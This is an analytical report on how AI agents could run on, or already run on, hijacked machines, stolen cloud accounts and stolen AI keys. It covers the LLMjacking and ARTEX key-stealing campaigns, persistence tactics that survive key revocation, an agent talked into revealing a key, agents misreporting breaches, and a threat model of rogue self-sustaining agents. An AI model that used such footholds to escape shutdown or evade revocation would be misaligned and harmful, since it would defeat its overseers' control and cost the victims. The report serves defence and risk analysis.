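# Rogue AI agents on compromised machines and stolen cloud accounts

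## Running on machines and accounts that belong to someone else

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that carries out many steps towards a goal. Most agents run on hardware their users own or rent, under accounts their users opened. But an agent can also run on computers and accounts that an intruder has taken over. Ordinary malware already runs this way, and so does the software criminals use to mine cryptocurrency without the owner's permission (cryptojacking). A rogue agent is one that acts outside the control of its developer and of anyone entitled to direct it. If a rogue agent ran on stolen machines and accounts, several safeguards might fail together, because each depends on knowing who the customer is, and the customer on record would be the victim.

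### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened, the model returns text, and the program executes any command in that text and sends back the result. Running a trained model is called inference, and the loop stops without it. The loop also needs a machine to run the commands, a network connection to reach other machines, and credentials that other systems accept.

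The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, drew up a more demanding list for agents that spread by copying themselves. Its *RepliBench* tests whether an agent can obtain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deploy them on new machines, obtain money or computing power, and persist, which means keeping access through restarts, password changes and partial clean-up. An agent that stays where it is doesn't need the weights, as long as someone else's computer runs the model for it.

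A victim can supply all of this without knowing it. Each compromised machine or stolen account that an intruder can currently use is a foothold, and the same tool can exploit both kinds. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes attackers who used an AI security-testing tool to search web servers they had already broken into. In other cases, they used valid credentials obtained elsewhere to explore victims' accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

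An agent running on a compromised machine can use the machine's network connection and benefit from that connection's good reputation. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's incident responders watched an attacker set up a group of agents inside an organisation's cloud, where every request they sent came from that organisation's legitimate internet address. Intruders can also collect credentials in bulk once they are inside. Google found an attackers' server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services. An API key is a secret string that lets software use a paid service at the key owner's expense.

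### Where the model runs

Of the four needs, inference matters most for control, because whoever runs the model can stop the agent. There are three arrangements.

The model may stay on its developer's servers while the agent's commands take effect elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted inside its own network and that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. If someone notices such activity, the developer can stop the agent by stopping inference, however many outside machines the agent has reached. The agent also cannot easily move to other machines. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that a model reached through a developer's interface cannot transfer its own weights. When they had Claude and GPT models break into test machines and install a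 working model there, the installed model had to be a different, freely downloadable one.

Inference may instead come from a stolen API key or from a model that its owner has left open to the internet. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, the use of someone else's language model or AI account without permission and at the owner's expense. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which someone used a misconfigured model server as the reasoning engine of an automated attack tool. The server ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, which requires no login by default. The operator faced no quota and received no invoice. The tool requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial models that Ollama does not offer. Clark infers from this that the operator had redirected the tool from a paid service to a free one.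 All its targets were private practice machines, so the tool was in development. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports three other operators who used the firm's decoy servers in a similar way between March and May 2026.

The supply of such servers is large. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning firm Censys, counted 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days. That total overstates the supply, because more than a third of the hosts appeared only once and a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

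A stolen key and an exposed server are equally useful to an agent, but the company that issued the key can cancel it. An exposed server has no issuer, so defenders have to rely on its owner, and Clark observes that if strangers have found a server, its owner is not watching it.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent brings its model with it and runs it on the seized machine. This requires an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run without an account with its developer. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself) that works this way and released it on an isolated test network. Compromised machines with a suitable graphics processor (GPU) ran the model, and weaker machines, down to small connected devices, sent queries to them. No AI company was involved in running the model,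 so none could refuse a request or revoke access.

Hardware limits this last arrangement. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied took up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre GPUs; the smaller ones needed one. Few internet-facing servers have these GPUs, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers that do is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The exposed servers that SentinelLABS counted may not be powerful enough, since the most common size of model on them was 8 to 14 billion parameters and the smallest that Air and colleagues tested had 27 billion.

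### Compromised hosts and stolen accounts

A compromised host is a computer that an intruder has broken into. A stolen cloud account gives an intruder access to computers that a provider runs, and the provider can close the account. According to SentinelLABS, a cloud company can disable a machine, revoke its credentials or cut its connection, but these options often do not exist for a computer in someone's home or on a small hosting service. Sometimes nobody knows whom to contact. Between 16 and 19 per cent of the exposed hosts, depending on the method, could not be classified by network type.

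Hacked machines and stolen accounts overlap in practice. A hacked machine may be rented from a large cloud provider, which can switch it off even though nobody stole the account. A stolen account can also be used to start new machines. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intrusion in which an attacker using language models went from leaked AWS keys to full administrative control in under ten minutes, then started a publicly reachable server that offered a way back in without any AWS credentials. Cancelling the leaked keys would not have removed that access, but either the account's owner or AWS could have removed it by shutting down the server.

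### Identity controls and technical defences

A customer check, or KYC ("know your customer"), is how a provider verifies a customer's identity, usually when the customer opens an account. In an early AISI test, every model failed to get past a simple mock check using a fabricated identity card and a matching photograph, though AISI expected this to change as image generators improved. An agent on a stolen account avoids the check because the account's owner has already passed it.

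Account-level revocation means cancelling the keys, sessions or account through which someone uses a service. Companies also revoke access to their own internal systems. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for enterprise security, gives the example of an AI sales agent that passes the first check because it and the person prompting it both have valid certificates and identities. The system then monitors how the agent uses its access and can withdraw some or all of it if the pattern looks like theft.

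An agent registry would link an AI agent's identifier or credential to a responsible person or organisation, so that a website receiving a request from the agent could find out who that is. How much this helps depends on whether agents present the credential and services ask for it.

Network defences target the traffic between machines. Defenders can filter it, divide a network into segments, or seize the servers from which someone directs a group of compromised machines. These measures work best against an agent whose model runs on another machine, because the agent must keep contacting the model. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, a weak device cut off from every GPU machine would have had no model to reason with, but removing any one GPU machine would not have stopped the rest.

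Endpoint defence covers the controls on a machine, such as patching, malware detection and removal. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-serving processes and network scanning as signs of an agent installing its own model, but legitimate AI work produces much of the same activity. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a detector for unapproved agents on company computers, concedes that an endpoint detector cannot beat a determined local administrator. This refers to employees who hide an agent, but an intruder who has gained administrator rights is in much the same position.

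### The common-cause argument

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same condition. Safeguards against rogue agents could fail this way too.

1. Customer checks, account-level revocation and agent registries each act on a party who registered with somebody.
2. An agent using a victim's machine or account never registered. The registered party, if there is one, is the victim.
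3. So all three controls fail, and for one reason.
4. Only network and endpoint defences remain.

Guan and colleagues come close to saying this when they call centralised safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. But their claim covers only refusals and rate limits at commercial AI companies, and it depends on the worm running local weights on seized machines. The argument is strongest in that case. It plainly overreaches where the developer still runs the model, because the developer can stop inference without knowing who registered what.

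The argument applies only partly to stolen accounts and keys. It works well enough for customer checks, since the provider verified a real person but someone else is using the account. It mostly works for registries too, since a service that turned away unregistered agents would stop an agent with no credential but admit one with a credential stolen from a registered owner. It applies poorly to revocation, because cancelling a key cuts off everyone who holds it, including the thief, even if nobody knows who the thief is.

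The conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that nobody can revoke a stolen account in time, which is the premise most open to doubt. "In time" presumably means before the agent has replaced the foothold it is about to lose, so revocation does not have to be instant. Suppose that each foothold yields *r* new ones a day and lasts *d* days. The agent's holdings grow if *r* × *d* is greater than 1 and shrink if it is less. At one new foothold every ten days (*r* = 0.1), an agent whose footholds last three weeks grows its holdings (*r* × *d* = 2.1), while one that loses each foothold after a day dies out (*r* × *d* = 0.1).

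Some evidence suggests that an intruder can use stolen access for weeks before the owner notices. In March 2026 an attacker found an agent dashboard that a researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unintentionally exposed to the internet. The attacker took an API key from it and used roughly $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR gives ordinary reasons for the delay. Its staff were used to huge volumes of requests and to spurious errors, its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider was rejecting, and the developer had donated the credits, so no bill alerted anyone. The attacker had also added a login key to the machine, and would still have had access to it if METR had only cancelled the API key. Once METR understood what had happened, it stopped the machine and replaced every credential on it.

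SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports an older case, from 2024, in which the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key. AWS flagged the leak the same day but took some weeks to apply its quarantine policy. Permiso intentionally left the key active as a decoy, so we can infer little from the case about what an alert owner would have done.

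By contrast, *Optional Traps* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which a defended system served bait credentials to attacking agents. Three agents took the bait and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the system served it. The system refused their 58 later requests, while other agents continued undisturbed. Three captures is a small sample, and misuse is easier to detect with bait, which no honest user has a reason to touch, than with a real key, where the honest user's traffic hides the thief's.

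On this evidence, cancelling a stolen key takes seconds, but noticing the theft can take weeks. Whether the key is cancelled in time therefore depends mostly on who is watching the account and what they can see, which varies between victims. The cases below show how long each foothold lasted after misuse began, what ended it, and whether the intruder had another by then.

### Rogue agents and agents that criminals direct

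Most of the evidence from real intrusions concerns agents that do what a criminal tells them. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign, uncovered by Amazon, in which agents stole API keys and pooled them to pay for the inference behind further thefts. The campaign's operators had told the agents which countries to work through and in what order, and sample instructions put mainland Chinese targets and government domains off limits. Although the agents were funding their own operation, they were under someone's control and so were not rogue, however much damage they did.

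Criminal campaigns can still show which controls an agent on a victim's account gets past and how long it keeps its access. A provider receives the same requests on a stolen key whether a person or a model chose the goal, and an unpatched server is equally open to both.

Attacks with human operators are weaker evidence that a rogue agent would survive. A human operator can rent a new server after a takedown, pay a bill, or appear on camera for a customer check. The attackers in TechRadar's account ran their tool from Alibaba's cloud, on infrastructure that somebody had to arrange. If a criminal's operation outlives a round of revocations, the criminal may be the reason. It is safer to infer that a control that defeats an agent with human help would probably defeat a comparable agent without it.

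Criminal cases also cannot show that any agent would do this on its own. Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a system can copy itself if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. Their experiments measured only capability, since the prompt told the agents what to do. On propensity they cite AISI, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured capability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also note that a frontier model acting alone would face a barrier that criminals avoid by downloading an open-weight model. It would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's control or recreate them, and then find hardware able to run them, unless it handed its task to a smaller model that anyone can download.

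## Cryptocurrency mining on stolen cloud accounts

Some cryptocurrencies reward people with new coins for contributing computing power to the currency's network, which is known as mining. Mining requires hardware and electricity, and when someone mines on a stolen cloud account, the account's owner pays for both. Criminals have done this for years without AI, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how quickly an intruder can put a stolen account to work and how the owner gets it back.

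### The campaign of November 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and reached multiple customers' accounts. The intruder held valid credentials for users with near-administrator rights. AWS does not explain how the credentials leaked, but says the intruder needed them and exploited no flaw in AWS's own services.

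Mining software was running within ten minutes of the intruder's first access. Scripts first checked how many servers the account could start and what the stolen credentials permitted. They then created 14 groups of servers, each set to run 20 and able to grow to 999. In some accounts they also created more than 50 clusters of containers, which are packaged programs that need no dedicated server. When the groups had used up their quota, the scripts started more servers directly until the account had no allowance left.

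The container that held the miner was downloaded more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a public library of containers, where it is no longer available. The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. AWS's sample request is for ten copies of the miner at a time, so one account with 50 clusters could produce about 500 downloads.

The intruder also made the miners harder to remove. On every server, the intruder switched on a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion. The owner had to switch it off before deleting the server, and an automatic clean-up tool might fail because of it. The intruder also created a function (a small program that the cloud runs on request) that anyone could call over the internet, and a new user with its own key and permission to send email, apparently for phishing. None of this locked the owner out, but if the owner had cancelled only the stolen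 key, the new user would still have had access.

GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, detected the campaign because the requests were unusual for those accounts and came from an unfamiliar network and location, and because the new servers contacted known mining addresses. AWS's engineers then recognised the same techniques in one account after another and alerted the customers.

It is less clear how the campaign ended. AWS and The Hacker News (2025), which received AWS's findings before their publication in December, both called the campaign ongoing. According to TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials*, AWS said it had since dealt with the problem. AWS does not say how many victims there were or how long the miners ran in any account. It also has a product to promote, GuardDuty, and its report would leave out any intrusion that GuardDuty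 missed. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast mining starts, but it provides little evidence of how long attackers can keep using a stolen account.

### Two hours in one AWS account

Brucato and Clark (2026), of the cloud-security firm Sysdig, reconstruct a single intrusion almost minute by minute in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. Theirs is the original report of the case that HotHardware covered. On 28 November 2025, an intruder found AWS keys in storage folders that the victim had left open to the public. The intruder was searching for folders with names typical of AI tools, and these held data for AI models.

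The keys belonged to a user who could read much of the account and edit its functions but was not an administrator. One of those functions had more rights than the user, and the intruder used it to get an administrator's keys.

| Time since the theft of the keys | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | The intruder gains administrator rights |
| 11 minutes | The intruder creates a new administrator |
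| 58 minutes | The intruder makes the first of 13 calls to AI models at the victim's expense |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | The intruder begins trying to start GPU servers, and gets one at $32.77 an hour |
| 1 hour 51 minutes | The intruder loses access |

Brucato and Clark count 19 identities that the intruder controlled. Fourteen were separate sessions under six roles, which are sets of permissions that a user takes on for a limited time. The other five were users, four of them the victim's and one that the intruder created. The defender therefore had 11 users and roles to find and secure quickly, because the intruder could stay in the account with any one of them.

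The evidence that a language model helped is fairly strong. The code was heavily commented and appeared very quickly. The intruder tried to enter accounts whose numbers were the digits in ascending or descending order, and one script tried to fetch code from a repository that does not exist. Models often invent details like these. The evidence doesn't show whether a model chose the steps or a person chose them and asked a model for code.

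The intruder became an administrator in eight minutes but lost the account within two hours. Brucato and Clark do not identify who cut off the access, or how. The intruder's files included a design for a function that would give new credentials for AI models to anyone who visited its address, but the intruder had not deployed it before losing access. The intruder had also shut down the GPU server after five minutes, for reasons Brucato and Clark could not determine.

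### What miners earn and what victims lose

Mining turns stolen computing into money very inefficiently. In 2022 Sysdig attributed just over $8,100 of cryptocurrency to TeamTNT, a criminal group known for attacking cloud systems, and estimated that the mining cost victims more than $430,000, or about $53 for each dollar mined. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* explains that the estimate covers one campaign, with ten cryptocurrency wallets and more than 10,000 compromised machines, so the average machine earned the group about 80 cents at most. Sysdig may have missed some wallets, in which case the true ratio would be lower.

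The ratio was much lower in the court case against Charles Parks, who obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers in 2021 and mined nearly $1 million with it (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, 2025). That is about $3.50 of loss for each dollar mined. Parks opened his own accounts under various names and company affiliations rather than stealing them, talked the providers into giving him higher limits, and put off their questions about unpaid bills. In both cases the miner made far less than the computing was worth, but the cases differ in their years, hardware and probably coins, so neither ratio can be applied to cryptojacking in general.

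The account's owner usually bears the loss, at least at first. Google Cloud tells customers that they are financially responsible for charges on resources they failed to secure, although it investigates reports of unauthorised charges. Owners therefore have good reason to watch their bills, and mining raises those bills because a miner has to run many machines to earn a worthwhile amount.

### How an owner or a provider takes an account back

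Revocation can work on a stolen account even if nobody has identified the thief, because the cloud provider checks permissions on every request. The account's owner, unlike a criminal customer, also wants the provider to refuse the thief's requests. But the owner's software may be using the same credential, so revocation tends to interrupt the owner's business too.

The obvious response to a stolen key is to disable it. AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity* advises the owner to create a new key, deactivate the old one and check that their application still runs before deleting anything. If the application breaks, the owner may temporarily reactivate the old key. This is sensible advice for keeping a business running, but the thief can also use the old key while it is active.

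A thief who has a long-lived key can use it to get temporary credentials, which may keep working after the key is disabled. Kruse's *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, an AWS guide from about 2014, warned that replacing the key does not cancel temporary credentials already issued, which at that time lasted from 15 minutes to 36 hours. AWS sessions under a role now last one hour by default and 12 hours at most.

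Nobody can revoke a temporary AWS credential before it expires, but AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that the owner can get the same effect by removing the permissions attached to it, which AWS evaluates at every request. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that does this for a role. It blocks everyone who took on the role before the owner pressed it, or within about 30 seconds afterwards, and honest users may lose unsaved work. Sessions started later are unaffected, so the owner also has to deal with any working key the thief could use to start a new one. If the owner can tell which session is the thief's, AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* also provides for blocking only that session.

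Google Cloud has a similar problem with service accounts, which are identities for programs rather than people. These accounts' temporary tokens normally last up to an hour, or up to 12 if the customer has extended the limit, and nobody can cancel them individually. The owner can disable the whole service account, but every program that relies on it immediately loses access until the account is switched back on. Google advises waiting at least an hour before doing so, because a stolen token that hasn't expired would start working again.

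The owner must then find whatever the intruder added. AWS tells customers to deactivate users they did not create, delete unfamiliar keys and roles, and look for unknown servers in every region where AWS operates, including those the customer has never used. AWS also suggests noting when each suspicious key was last used, and for which service, before deleting it.

This search matters most when the intruder has prepared for the owner to revoke the stolen key. Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, investigated an AWS intrusion that started from a leaked key. The intruder had set up a function that could create new users on request. It would have kept working after the owner cancelled the key, so the owner had to find it to remove the intruder for good. Thieves may also share a leaked key or use it from many places. Datadog saw five internet addresses try this one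 within 150 minutes.

### What the provider can do on its own

Cloud providers can act without waiting for the account owner. When AWS believes that a key has leaked, it can attach a quarantine policy to the user the key belongs to. The latest version of the policy, from March 2026, stops that user from starting servers, creating users or keys, changing functions and calling AI models. These were the intruder's main actions in Sysdig's case. According to Sysdig, AWS automatically applies the quarantine when it finds a key in a public code repository on GitHub.

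AWS designed the quarantine to leave existing resources alone, which avoids disrupting the victim's business but presumably also leaves any active miner running. The policy restricts only the user or role it is attached to, so an intruder who has already created a second user may still have access through that one. Because miners start within ten minutes, the quarantine is far more useful if it is applied before the intruder arrives.

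Google Cloud goes further and by default disables any service account key it finds exposed publicly, though customers can choose to have it wait for signs of abuse. Neither provider's scan of public sites will find a key that a thief has copied from a private machine and not published.

Suspension is the bluntest measure because it stops everything in a project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources) along with the intruder. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* explain that suspending a project shuts down its workloads and locks out its owners, who must appeal to get it back. After nine months, Google marks the project for deletion. In an emergency, Google may suspend a project without warning. In a 2024 version of its guidance, it promised to answer appeals within two business days.

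Two customers have described being suspended by Google, though neither description has been independently confirmed. The post *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, on a Google developer forum, says that Google shut down a live service without warning or identifying the credentials or resources involved. Tanveer116004 (2026) made a similar complaint and believed the suspension was a false alarm because there were no fraudulent charges. The suspension also locked this customer out of the console, so nobody at the company could read the logs or replace the keys, as Google asks victims of a compromise to do.

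These complaints help explain why providers hesitate. A provider that suspends every suspicious account at once will sometimes shut down an honest business, and it usually knows less than the owner about what normal activity in the account looks like. AWS's standard notice, as quoted in Columbia University's *AWS API Key Compromised*, gives customers five days to respond before AWS may suspend the account, an approach that relies on the owner reading the email.

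Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?* cites a 2023 finding that project owners took no corrective action after Google tried to contact them in 42 per cent of incidents with leaked keys. The figure doesn't distinguish owners who ignored the message from owners who never saw it, but the thief benefits equally either way. As at METR, most of the delay may come before anyone acts. After that, leftover sessions can add hours to the delay if nobody blocks them.

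### How many stolen accounts a thief holds at once

If a thief steals accounts at a steady rate, the number they can use at any moment settles at the number stolen per day multiplied by the average number of days each account stays usable.

In a hypothetical example, a gang steals 20 accounts a day and keeps each for an average of ten days, so it has 200 usable accounts on average. If owners and providers cut the average time to one day, the gang has 20. If they cut it to one hour, the gang has about 0.8 (20 ÷ 24), and if the thefts happen at random times, it has no account about 43 per cent of the time.

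In all three cases the gang still steals 20 accounts a day, or 7,300 a year, and the victims still have to clean up every one. Revocation only shortens the time the gang can use each account. Reducing the thefts takes other measures, such as those AWS recommends after the November campaign: temporary credentials in place of permanent keys, a second login factor, and no more permissions than a user needs. Revoking keys also doesn't stop attackers who get in through unpatched servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds* reports that in December 2025 several groups were installing miners through a software flaw, React2Shell, within 48 hours of its disclosure.

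In the earlier calculation with *r* × *d*, the agent died out if its footholds were too short-lived, because each new foothold came from an existing one. Here the gang steals accounts using leaked keys from an outside supply, so it can lose every account one day and have new ones the next. An agent might gain footholds in either way, or both.

The average can also mislead if a few owners respond very slowly. Suppose the invented gang still steals 20 accounts a day and they last ten days on average, but 19 of every 20 owners react in a day and the twentieth takes 181 days. Of the 200 usable accounts, 181 then belong to inattentive owners. Cutting the alert owners' response time from a day to an hour lowers the total only to about 182, while cutting the inattentive owners' from 181 days to 30 lowers it to 49. Many owners fail to act on Google's warnings, so the real distribution could well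 be lopsided in this way. If it is, the most useful thing a provider can do is act for the owners who don't answer.

### What an agent needs and a miner does not

A miner can run on almost any processor. In AWS's case, the software used every processor core it found, and each copy ran independently. An AI agent, by contrast, needs either a server with enough GPU memory for a capable model or access to a model that someone else runs.

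Air and colleagues thought that suitable GPUs were scarce among vulnerable machines on the internet, but an intruder with a stolen cloud account can rent a GPU server at the owner's expense. In Sysdig's case, the intruder started a server whose eight GPUs had 320 gigabytes of memory in total, which should be ample for the 119-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues copied. However, the intruder failed five times to get a more powerful server because AWS had none available, and many accounts will have quotas that rule out large GPU servers.

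One such server, left running for three weeks at $32.77 an hour, would cost the victim about $16,500. That would alarm a small company, though a large one with many AI projects might not notice. A mining fleet is easier to spot because it has to be big to be worth running. An agent also has little reason to mine, since it could run a model directly on the stolen computing. On the two ratios above, it would have to steal between $3.50 and $53 of computing to mine one dollar to spend on inference.

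GuardDuty detects miners partly by their contact with known mining addresses, but an agent's traffic to a model may look like any other customer's. The rest of AWS's evidence would still apply, because an agent would look as odd as a miner if it used stolen credentials from a strange location and made requests that the account's owner never makes.

A miner that loses a server loses only the income from that server, and the next copy can start from nothing. An agent in the middle of a long task needs its record of what it has done, along with any credentials it has collected. If these exist only in the account it loses, it has to begin again. To avoid that, it must keep copies elsewhere, which gives defenders another place to find. The invented gang with 0.8 accounts could still make a little money from mining in the hours when it had one, but an agent in the same position would keep losing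 its progress unless its record was safe elsewhere.

An agent could do without a GPU server by calling models through the victim's account, as the intruder in Sysdig's case did. The intruder's 13 calls went to nine models, including an image generator, so they look more like someone checking what was available than an agent at work. An agent might make hundreds of calls during one task, and AWS would run the model for each one. If AWS quarantined the user behind those calls, the agent would need another source of inference before it could take its next step.

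## Criminal AI agents that run on stolen AI keys

An agent that calls models through one stolen key stops when someone cancels that key. In autumn 2026, Amazon found criminals whose agents avoided this by continually stealing AI keys and adding the working ones to a shared pool. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

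### How the agents paid for their own inference

A developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026. The operator gives it a target and an objective. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, a planning agent then divides the objective into smaller tasks for worker agents. The worker agents carry out these tasks with security tools and use a language model to interpret the results. ARTEX comes without a model, so the operator must connect one.

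In the most prominent campaign, the agents began by searching the internet for publicly accessible AI applications. They favoured gateways, programs that companies use to send requests to several AI providers from one place, because a single gateway can hold keys for all of them. They also searched public code and software packages for keys developers had left in by mistake. Amazon stressed that the agents mostly looked for familiar weaknesses in the applications, such as default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and known flaws.

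The agents then tested each key they found. According to Cybernews, the operators told them to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could access. Working keys went into the pool, which supplied the inference for the next round of searching. Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining".

For that to be true, a stolen key has to provide more inference before someone cancels it than the agents spend finding the next one. Suppose finding a working key takes $100 of inference and each key provides $50 a day. The pool then grows if keys last more than two days on average and shrinks if they last less. These figures are invented, but they show that a spending limit can be as effective as fast revocation. A key capped at $80 would never repay the cost of finding it, even if nobody noticed the theft.

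### What Amazon saw and what it could not verify

Amazon learned about the campaign from MadPot, its network of decoy servers. AWS says decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents from 3 October to 5 November 2026. These decoys posed as popular services for reaching language models, and the agents presumably mistook them for real ones.

An agent's program sends the record of its work with each request to the model, so whoever receives the request can read that record. When the agents called the decoys, they sent Amazon their operators' instructions, the names of their targets and their own descriptions of what they had done. Criminals run this risk whenever they use a stranger's model server, because it may belong to a security company.

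The agents' descriptions are weak evidence about the victims. They name hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily breached all of them, and it could not independently verify every outcome. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Check Point, a security company that examined ARTEX control panels, found agents that failed and hallucinated successes. An agent that hallucinated a break-in would record it along with any real ones.

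Amazon attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to separate groups linked to China. It based this on the simplified Chinese in the instructions, the time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. The groups had different aims, and one campaign used deepfakes to try to get past customer checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

Press accounts disagree about when the key-stealing campaign ended. Cybernews reports that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November, while Columbus Post says the agents kept contacting the decoys until the middle of the month. AWS's own account gives 5 November as the last day of the captures, which Cybernews may have mistaken for the end of the campaign. Cybernews also reports that Amazon notified AWS customers who might be affected, which would have helped those who replaced their keys. But many of the stolen keys were for other companies' AI services, and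 Google's experience with its own warnings suggests that many owners do nothing. It seems safer to assume that the number of working stolen keys fell than that it dropped to zero.

### What the FBI's alert adds

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) is dated 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives the same date for Amazon's post, so the alert is not a follow-up to it. The alert is broader than Amazon's findings, covering attacks since at least August on banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others, but it contains little new evidence. Cybernews points out that it summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents.

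Some details changed from one report to another. The FBI says an attack on ConnectWise, a software supplier, gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), which traces the case to Microsoft, describes attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts, so the number of successful break-ins could be much lower.

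ARTEX can connect to Claude, GPT, Grok and several Chinese models. According to the alert, DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attackers' installations that researchers examined, because they were capable and fairly cheap and had no observable safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing. Attackers spending a victim's money would have little reason to choose a model for its price, so many ARTEX operators presumably pay for their own inference. If so, the pool that Amazon found may not be the usual way to run these agents.

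The FBI also gives some evidence that endpoint defences work. In one of the techniques it lists, intruders tried to move to domain controllers, the servers that manage logins across a company's network, and endpoint protection blocked them. The agents also produce a lot of conspicuous traffic, but some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, which leaves defenders little time to react.

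The attacks continued after Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October and denied any part in the crimes. Other people already had copies, and someone was selling a commercial edition. YAC News cites an analysis in which the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions.

Nobody has a good count of the operators. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 1,608 live installations that anyone on the internet could reach. Censys found 1,465, but about 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 that look distinct. Some installations may belong to legitimate testers, and neither count includes those behind a firewall.

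### How far the agents work without a person

In October 2026 Symantec, another security company, used a decoy to capture the instructions of a different attack agent. The instructions gave the agent about 74 tools and let it take up to 100,000 steps without approval. The decoy executed nothing, so the capture shows how much freedom the operator gave the agent but not how many real victims it had, if any.

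Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an intruder that MadPot recorded on a fake server offering tools to AI systems. The intruder began testing fake cloud credentials within ten seconds of finding them. It then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, and asked for a key to Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers call AI models. It also tried five ways of getting data out, changing method after each failure. AWS has moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent. The fake environment had no owner who might have interrupted the intruder, so the case is better evidence of its speed than of its chances in a company with working defences.

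In Google's September 2026 case, an intruder set up a group of AI agents inside a real organisation's cloud. According to Biometric Update, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks to plan, build and run the whole campaign in less than six hours. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials, fixed technical problems and switched internet addresses without manual help. They took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

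Owners often need much longer than six hours to notice a theft. An organisation that reviewed its cloud activity every morning could have missed the entire campaign. Cancelling the first victim's credentials the next day would have removed the agents from that cloud, but the attacker would still have had the thousands of credentials stolen elsewhere, and each owner would have had to discover the theft separately.

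The METR theft lasted much longer, and it suggests that one badly monitored key can be worth more to a thief than a large pool of small ones. The attacker got the key by asking METR's own agent, through its exposed dashboard, to reveal it. The attacker then used the key for three weeks, at a cost that METR estimates at $600,000, or about $28,600 a day. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ARTEX operators run large attacks for a few hundred dollars each. At $300 per attack, the credits taken from METR would have covered roughly 2,000 attacks, though the actual number could be very different because prices vary so much between models.

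### The market for stolen inference

Criminals can buy AI access that someone else pays for from other criminals, so they do not need agents that steal keys. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation that researchers at Pillar Security followed in December 2025 and January 2026. One party scanned the internet for exposed AI services, another tested them, and a marketplace resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day.

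At those discounts, a seller who finds buyers at the advertised prices earns 40 to 60 cents for each dollar of inference the victim pays for. The victim loses about $1.70 to $2.50 for each dollar the thief makes, compared with $3.50 to $53 in the two mining cases. This difference helps explain why thieves have become interested in AI accounts. Google saw more buyers and sellers of these accounts during 2026, and the average advertised price more than doubled.

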